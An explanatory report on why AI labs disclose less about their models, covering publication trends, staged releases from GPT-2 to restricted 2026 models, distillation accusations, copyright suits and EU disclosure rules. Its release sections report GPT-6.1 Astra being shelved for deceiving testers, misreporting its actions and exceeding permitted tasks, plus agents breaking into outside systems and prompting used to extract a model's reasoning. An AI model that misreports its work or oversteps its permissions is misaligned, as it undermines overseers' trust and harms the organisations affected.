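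This is a much clearer decline than anything in the transparency index, and it covers the years on both sides of GPT-4. But the mix of developers changed here too. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 models and universities produced one on their own. Universities have stronger reasons to release code, so the share of models with open code would have fallen as universities produced fewer of them, even if every company had kept its old policy. Epoch also chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations.

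In the same database, the largest published parameter counts rose for years and then levelled off at around a trillion, where they have stayed for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish this number for several of their largest models, so the biggest models are missing from these figures, and the levelling off doesn't show that models stopped growing. The companies have also stopped publishing the size of the training data and the length of training for these models.

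Epoch can still estimate the computing power used to train a model, and its estimates have kept rising. It calculates them from what is known about the developer's chips and how long they ran, or from the model's size and the amount of training data, as one can do for GPT-3. When it has neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose computing power it knows. A chart of training computation can therefore look complete even when the developers have disclosed nothing, so it isn't evidence of openness.

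Stanford HAI's AI Index also reports that companies became less transparent in 2025, with the average score falling to 40 after rising from 37 to 58. It takes these scores from the transparency index, so it doesn't independently confirm that index's finding.

Paper counts are the most direct test of whether companies publish less, and they mostly show a modest fall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. The share has since fallen by 14%, which must be a relative decline, from about 11% to between 9% and 10%.

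*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell noticeably. The paper sometimes describes this as a fall in the number of industry papers, but its chart shows percentages. Together, the conferences grew tenfold over the decade, so companies could have published more papers each year and still lost share to universities.

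The drop is steeper among the most cited papers. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 17 of the 100 most cited AI publications from 2021, 19 from 2022, and six from 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 from 2024, more than the six credited to all of industry. The industry category must therefore exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, so some of the drop could come from more collaboration. Citations also take years to build up, so the 2024 list may still change.

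The decline starts at different times in different series. The conference and funding figures were already at or past their peak by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and Google's stricter rules. If companies were already pulling back from conferences then, the commercial race over chatbots can't have started the decline, though it may have made it worse. The figures for the most cited papers are much more consistent with the race as the cause, since industry was still doing well on that measure in 2022. None of these series separates the frontier labs from hundreds of other companies, so a sharp fall at OpenAI might not show up in an average that includes banks and carmakers.

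Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of experimental papers offering their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic ones, reversing the earlier pattern. The researchers counted any mention of a link to code and didn't check whether the link worked or the code was complete, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

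This is compatible with what Epoch's database shows about training code, because most conference papers are about a technique or a small experiment and very few describe a flagship product. A company can release all the code for a paper on a minor technique and none for the model it sells. AI research as a whole has become much more open, while the most capable models have become less so.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be those that no longer give them an edge, as the prediction would lead us to expect. That would explain why there are proportionally fewer of these papers and why they are better documented, but the researchers didn't measure how valuable any paper was to a competitor. They also suggest that the people who still publish from inside companies may be former academics who have kept their habits.

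### Company choice or competitive pressure?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index researchers' summary of their results, concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much priority it chooses to give transparency, rather than on industry-wide pressures.

Wan and colleagues base their argument on how widely the companies' scores differ. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. They add that even without those three companies, scores on every large topic in this group range from 0% to 90%. This is true of computing power and of how companies acquire data, but not of the size and composition of the data, where Writer had the second-highest score after IBM, at only 40%.

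If the finding is right, it is a problem for structural explanations, which imply that another company in the same position would have done much the same. IBM operates in the same industry as OpenAI, under the same copyright law and with many of the same potential customers, yet it published nearly everything the researchers asked for. So the AI industry itself doesn't seem to force companies to be secretive.

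A defender of the prediction can reply that competition also explains IBM's openness, because IBM has less to protect than OpenAI and competes for a different kind of customer. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, far less than a frontier lab spends on a flagship, and no rival at the frontier would gain much by copying it. IBM, Writer and AI21 also sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model may have to answer for what the model was trained on, so it has a reason to prefer a supplier that will tell it. IBM makes this point in its advertising. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers.

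The defender can also point to labs with similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to earn a high one, which is itself a structural explanation. They also concede that copyright suits and the competitive value of computing power can explain why companies disclose so little about inputs. They note that developers disclose the least about the models that probably took the most computing power to train.

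This last pattern fits commercial secrecy and safety concerns equally well, because the models that take the most computing power also tend to be the most capable.

The reply goes too far if it attributes every difference between companies to their competitive positions. Amazon also sells to businesses, and it scored 39. Google and Meta are both rich and make most of their money from advertising, but in 2025 Google's score fell by 6 points and Meta's by 29. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and 13 more things. If these companies were all responding to the same pressure, they had a good deal of freedom in how to respond.

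Most of that freedom, though, concerns matters of little use to a competitor. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes largely from usage data and policies. On computing power and the properties of their training data, both scored zero out of 14, and Google scored one. The researchers' conclusion is therefore convincing for transparency in general, and for the fall at Meta in particular. It is much weaker for training details at the frontier, where the labs that chose to be more transparent still kept almost the same things secret.

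Later editions may not settle the question, because Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise from 2026 now that European law requires summaries of that data.

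## Why are some models still released in stages when competition rewards speed?

Competition should make labs more secretive about their methods but quicker to launch products, because a lab loses some of its lead while it waits to sell a finished model. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back finished models or released them in stages, by model size, user group or function.

We can estimate the cost of a delay as we did the cost of publishing a paper, by again assuming that a month's lead is worth $200 million to a lab. Holding a model back for two months then costs $400 million. But if the lab blocks only the most dangerous functions and sells the rest, it might keep 95% of that value, so two months of restrictions would cost it $20 million. A restriction is therefore strong evidence that a lab put safety ahead of speed only if the restriction was expensive.

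### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a technical paper and a 124-million-parameter version, about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk, and it quoted the line in its Charter about publishing less for safety and security reasons.

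OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction from academics as largely negative. One complaint was that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not the company was right to withhold the model.

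In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it, and adopted the term "staged release". It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it gave selected research groups early access to the larger models and signed non-commercial agreements with some of them.

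OpenAI's research partners reported mixed results. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

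OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding and that few had explicit plans. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't easily see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

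Meanwhile, outsiders were building their own copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one in about a week, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy turned out to perform significantly worse than the original. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of the full-size model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. Their copy required about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

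Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had also released larger models by then, but OpenAI finished its planned stages anyway to give the field a complete test case.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the small version, because anyone determined enough could build the larger ones. They expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills. They also recommended better communication between labs, because the effect of one lab's decision depends on what the others publish. OpenAI had largely failed to learn how other groups' replications were going.

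GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence about whether safety can prevail over speed, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and lost very little revenue by waiting nine months. The release does count against the suspicion that the safety argument was a cover for commercial secrecy, since OpenAI published most of the method at the start and gave the model away at the end. With GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to the model and kept the method secret.

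### Selling access through an interface

OpenAI changed its approach in June 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, instead of releasing the weights. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, examines this change and the GPT-2 release through 42 interviews with AI researchers, some of them at OpenAI.

The API started as an internal tool. In early 2020 some researchers wanted to make GPT-3 easy for their colleagues to try, because OpenAI learned more about a large model as more people used it. According to a staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron, people then realised that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said this gave the company "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

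Releasing GPT-3 through an API also gave OpenAI the control over users that it had lost by releasing GPT-2's weights. It could vet developers who wanted to build products on the model, scan the text going in and out, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could block a risky use without withholding the whole model, and revise the rules as it learned more. It could also let academics study GPT-3 without trusting them with a copy.

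The same controls let OpenAI charge for the model. Shevlane writes that preventing misuse goes "hand-in-hand" with commercialisation, because both require control over access. He doesn't claim that OpenAI planned this, and the API may have been mainly a business strategy that also happened to protect against misuse. But another staff member saw it as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2", so safety was at least part of the reason.

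This arrangement works only if nobody else offers a similar model without controls. By Shevlane's count, outsiders undercut GPT-2's staged release within four to seven months. He attributes this to familiar methods, affordable computing, and cloud companies that wanted GPT-2 to be easy to train on their hardware. Training GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing power, and about two years later there was still no open copy. GPT-3's size protected both OpenAI's revenue and its safety rules.

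Weights can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Since GPT-3, a lab's refusal to release its weights has been weak evidence of its motives, because a lab could choose an API purely to make money or purely to prevent misuse. The delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper is better evidence of how competition affects timing. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI held the paper back for some months because of worries about AGI, but that this "doesn't really count". The staff were under pressure the whole time because it would be very damaging if someone else published first, so OpenAI was willing to wait only a short time.

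### The restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted it to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies and open-source maintainers whose software hundreds of millions of people rely on would get the model first, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers used them.

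Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but its eventual goal was for customers to use models of that class safely at scale.

To reach that goal, Anthropic made a pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published their system card in June, two months after the preview. Anyone can buy Fable, the version with stricter safeguards, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Anthropic wasn't always free to choose those organisations. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved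 it.

By November both versions had reached 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 refuses to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses) or help with most biology research. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. Anthropic has set no date for lifting these limits, but security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes.

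OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow in "the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

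OpenAI withheld Astra's advanced cyber functions for longer. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could review code for security problems but not create exploits, and that trusted Daybreak users would get more functions later. At launch, only a small group of testers had the full functions. By November, OpenAI also had a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, which a Business Today headline describes as able to find and exploit security flaws.

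Later in September OpenAI shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making it persistent and keeping it within its limits.

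### How much did the delays cost?

| Model | What the developer withheld | From whom | For how long | What it offered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Larger versions | Everyone except selected research partners | 3 to 9 months, depending on size | Smaller versions, free |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later about 200 | No general release planned | Opus models |
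| Claude Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Most cyber and biology functions | Customers without approval | Still in force in November 2026 | Fable, the same model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | Everyone except a small group of testers at launch | No fixed end date at launch | Astra without those functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | All customers | No new date when OpenAI shelved it | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |

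In most of these cases the developer could still sell a very similar model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards made almost no difference on that test. The gap is much larger for someone testing a bank's defences, but most customers want help with ordinary programming and office work, and for them Fable is practically the full model.

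Selective access can also bring in money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw selling its models for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A company that must vet customers before selling them its best security tools also learns which large organisations need those tools and can pay for them. Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, even if they are not in the cyber verification programme. This may be quite safe, because Anthropic controls what the product does with the model, but it also makes an enterprise subscription more attractive.

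The price of Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a commercial guide to Anthropic's products, lists it at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.7, which looks like a premium for exclusive access. But Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so some partners may have paid little or nothing at first.

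A staged release also attracts publicity. The 2019 complaint about media attention applies at least as well to a model that Apple and Google can use and the public can't. But a commercial advantage doesn't show that the stated reason was false. If Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, it was sensible to let the owners of that software use it first, whether or not this was good advertising. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, which would be an expensive way to get attention.

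GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI withheld it from all its customers. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI may well have lost business as a result. Six weeks later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on every test for which Anthropic published scores for both, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done better.

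Still, the failings that Jain described are also product defects. A business that hands its work to an AI agent doesn't want one that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face and another of its models got into an Australian health database, so one more incident could have been very damaging. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra lost OpenAI the advantage of an upgrade, but it still had these other new models to sell.

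A harder test would be a lab withholding a safe-seeming, well-behaved model for fear of misuse when it had nothing comparable to sell and a close rival was about to launch. None of these cases meets those conditions. They show that a lab will sacrifice something for safety, or at least for safety and reputation together, but not how much it would sacrifice.

Competition has had a clearer effect on how quickly access widens. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. About a week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and expanded its own programme to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. By the end of April, OpenAI planned to distribute its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more broadly than Anthropic had distributed Mythos (Dataconomy, 2026). Anthropic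 then added about 150 organisations to Glasswing and later opened its verification programmes to applications.

Rivalry isn't the only explanation for this. OpenAI had started its access programme in February, before Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had always presented its early restrictions as a way to give defenders a head start, which implies loosening them once defenders have had time to work. Safeguards can also improve. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the protection was just as robust. If that's true, the change made the product more useful without making it more dangerous. But a lab losing customers to a more permissive rival would also have a reason to block fewer requests, and outsiders can't easily tell a more accurate filter from a weaker one.

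Between April and November 2026, the two companies let many more people use their most capable models, but still described only briefly in their system cards how they had trained them. This is roughly what one would expect if competition gives labs reason to release products quickly and keep their methods private.

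## Was competition the cause, or were safety, security and lawsuits?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some revenue in 2026 by restricting what their most capable models could do, so safety does affect what labs release. But this doesn't show that safety is why labs stopped describing how they train their models. By 2023 they also had serious rivals and reason to worry about spies, copyright suits and bad publicity.

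More than one of these explanations can be true. A lab might hide its model's size from competitors and the names of its data sources from copyright lawyers. So for each explanation, it helps to ask what a lab would withhold, what it would keep publishing, and when it would start withholding.

| Explanation | What a lab would withhold | What it would go on publishing | When it would start |
|---|---|---|---|
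| Commercial rivalry | Anything that helps a rival catch up, however harmless | Test scores, safety tests, science unrelated to its products | When a strong rival appears or the market grows |
| Fear of misuse | Weights, dangerous functions and dangerous methods | Harmless methods, even valuable ones | When models become dangerous |
| Espionage and distillation | Weights, and outputs that are useful for training, such as raw reasoning | Facts that don't help a thief or a copier | When theft or copying becomes practical |
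| Copyright lawsuits | The sources of its data | Architecture, computing power, amount of data | When suits begin, or lawyers expect them |
| Reputation | Unflattering results | Flattering results and neutral technical facts | When the public and politicians start paying attention |

### Commercial rivalry

Google's case is the best test of timing. Its researchers published freely until February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, when Dean told them to hold back. Google's own models can't have become much more dangerous in three months, and it had been training on text from the web for years. The big change was that OpenAI had a very popular product built on Google's research.

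DeepMind's later six-month embargo also looks commercial. A method that could help someone build a weapon will still be dangerous after six months, and a short delay is little defence against a copyright suit. According to the newspaper extract in Slashdot, three former researchers said the papers DeepMind was most reluctant to share included those with innovations that competitors could exploit.

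The kind of information that labs stopped publishing also suggests that competition was the cause. Knowing how many layers GPT-4 has could help another lab decide how large a model to build and avoid an expensive mistake, but it would not help anybody write malware or win a copyright suit. The same is true of the computing power used in a training run and most of the run's settings.

But some of the secrecy is older than the chatbot race, as the conference figures suggest. OpenAI was already vague about some of GPT-3's data when it published the GPT-3 paper in 2020, though it may have had a commercial reason even then, because it was about to start selling access to the model.

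DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Zeki, 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. However, Anthropic says very little about how it trains its models, so people who moved there probably weren't looking for freedom to publish training methods.

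### Fear of misuse

OpenAI feared misuse before it faced commercial pressure. Sutskever wrote about misuse in 2016, and the company held back GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to sell. Fear of misuse also explains the 2026 restrictions on hacking functions better than any other motive, since some customers want to buy those functions most of all.

Concern about misuse is a much weaker explanation for the missing training details. The labs now publish long accounts of how well their models can break into computers, but refuse to say how much text they trained them on. Someone worried only about misuse would hardly think the amount of text was more dangerous to reveal.

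A defender of the safety explanation could reply that any detail is dangerous if it helps somebody else build a very capable model. On this view, even the number of layers, which looks harmless, matters because it could help a careless developer. Sutskever held a similar view in 2016. A lab that held it would keep almost the same secrecy about its methods whether it feared misuse or commercial rivals.

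The two explanations still differ in whom a lab would be willing to tell. A lab that feared only careless developers could share its methods in confidence with a careful competitor. But OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly feared leaks from outside evaluators to competitors in general, so they evidently wanted to keep information from careful labs too.

### Espionage and distillation

A spy who steals a model's weights doesn't need the paper, and labs protect weights with computer security, not by leaving numbers out of reports. Publishing a training method, though, gives foreign governments information they might otherwise have to steal. Fear of espionage is therefore a possible reason for keeping methods secret, but it is hard to tell apart from fear of competitors, who would learn the same things from the same paper.

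Fear of distillation is an easier explanation to test, because distilling a model requires only its outputs, not knowledge of its architecture. That fear can explain why OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning in 2024, but not why it withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) makes the most detailed accusation. Anthropic said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the labs had bought access from resellers that use large networks of accounts.

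MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, but some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

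These prompts are good evidence that hidden reasoning has some value to competitors. They also suggest that hiding it doesn't fully prevent copying, because a competitor can ask the model to produce a substitute.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But its post doesn't include the underlying records or a reply from any of the three companies.

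It is also hard to say how much the copying helped. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about 5% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That would be far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could be very useful for improving an existing one. DeepSeek's share would be only 150 million tokens. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges alone isn't enough to establish that.

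Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It complains that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions to distill its models.

Anthropic gave national security as its main worry, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and a foreign government could use it for surveillance or hacking. But MiniMax was about to release a model that would compete with Claude, and Anthropic complained that copying let competitors acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost. Preventing distillation is therefore partly a way to limit competition, unless the copier has no commercial ambitions.

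More disclosure might even reduce the problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that developers might be less willing to generate data on platforms that forbid it if they had to say how they collected or created their data.

### Copyright lawsuits

Developers who named their data sources made themselves easier to sue. In 2020, EleutherAI, a group that does AI research in the open, released a large collection of English text called the Pile. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Pile included Books3, which came from a site that distributes pirated books. In a 2021 research paper, Anthropic said one of its datasets came mostly from the Pile and included "32% internet books". Authors used that statement against the company when they sued it in 2024.

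Meta had a similar experience. It listed the data sources for its first LLaMA model in early 2023. In July, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued, claiming that Meta had trained LLaMA on pirated copies of their books. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it gave away the weights but no longer listed the sources. Meta must have prepared most of the Llama 2 paper before the suit, so if it left out the sources because of legal risk, its lawyers had already anticipated that risk.

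Secrecy makes such suits harder to bring. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that plaintiffs often cannot know what is in a training dataset when they file a complaint, and gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer didn't disclose this. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 22% of artists said developers had used their work for AI training, while 63% were unsure.

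Several works link the lawsuits to the decline in disclosure. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) observed that technology companies had tended to stop giving details of their datasets since the suits began. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that fear of legal risk may discourage developers from disclosing training data. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* said the suits had not meaningfully changed where companies got their data but had "drastically decreased" their transparency.

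Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, gave more direct evidence. According to *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*, she wrote that researchers at some companies had specifically blamed lawsuits for preventing them from releasing work on data. Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name the companies. EleutherAI also has a stake, because Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports that the Pile went offline under pressure from rightsholders.

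Looking at public-interest groups helps to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of competition, because these groups have few customers to lose to a competitor but publishers can still sue them. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* says people commonly cite the threat of litigation to explain why both companies and public-interest groups share less about their datasets.

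Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain most of the other missing details. A lab that worried only about copyright could say that it had trained on 15 trillion tokens without saying where they came from, and it could publish the model's architecture and how much computing power it used. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold most of these details.

The timing also fits the lawsuit explanation poorly, because OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, four months before Silverman's suit. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had already sued Stability AI over its image generator, so OpenAI's lawyers had some warning. But if they were worried about books, they may have been worried in 2020 as well, which would explain why OpenAI said so little about GPT-3's book collections.

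Later rulings have probably made it more sensitive for labs to name the sources of their training data. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an American court held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. This helps labs that bought their books and gives other labs more reason not to reveal that they didn't. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. Getty's main claim in its British case against Stability largely fell away when it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. A developer may therefore have a legal reason not to disclose even where it trains its models.

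### Reputation

A lab that wants to look good can be expected to hide unflattering findings, whether or not they would help a competitor. DeepMind is reportedly reluctant to publish papers that make Gemini look bad, which fits this explanation well, as does a dispute over economics at OpenAI.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of its economists, had written when he left that the research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI responded that its economists do rigorous work, including research on where AI may cause disruption.

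OpenAI (2026) said in its policy agenda the following June that it regularly publishes data on how workers and employers use its tools. Such data would be useful to economists, but OpenAI could publish it and still hold back a gloomier paper. To judge the complaint, outsiders would need to know what the team had written and what happened to it.

If the report is right, reputation is by far the best of the five explanations for this case. A forecast of job losses wouldn't help Google train a model or help a criminal use one. It might encourage politicians to regulate OpenAI. Avoiding regulation is a commercial motive in a broad sense, but it is different from fear of a rival catching up.

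Reputation can't account for much of the wider change. Disclosing GPT-4's size would not have embarrassed OpenAI, and the company might have liked to boast about it. The labs also publish plenty of embarrassing material in their system cards, including examples of models cheating and deceiving people.

### What happened when laws required disclosure

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content since August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce this until 2 August 2026. The obligation itself did not change on that date, so comparing what companies published before and after gives a rough test of whether they respond to incentives.

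Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and found only five by 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers complained that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers shortly before enforcement, by then including Google and OpenAI.

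The number then rose quickly, reaching 39 by 7 August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that such requests can lead to a formal investigation.

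By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August it had listed a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching. Still, well-funded companies that had gone months without publishing a summary published one around the time they could first be fined, which suggests that they had been able to comply all along.

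Developers mostly published as little as they could. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* explains that the official template accepts broad ranges for the amount of data, although campaigners had asked for exact figures. In August the Dublin group found that most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. None listed the specific websites they had crawled, although the template asks for them, and none mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in AI lawsuits.

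The tracker grades each summary for transparency, which covers how clear and complete it is, and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
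| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

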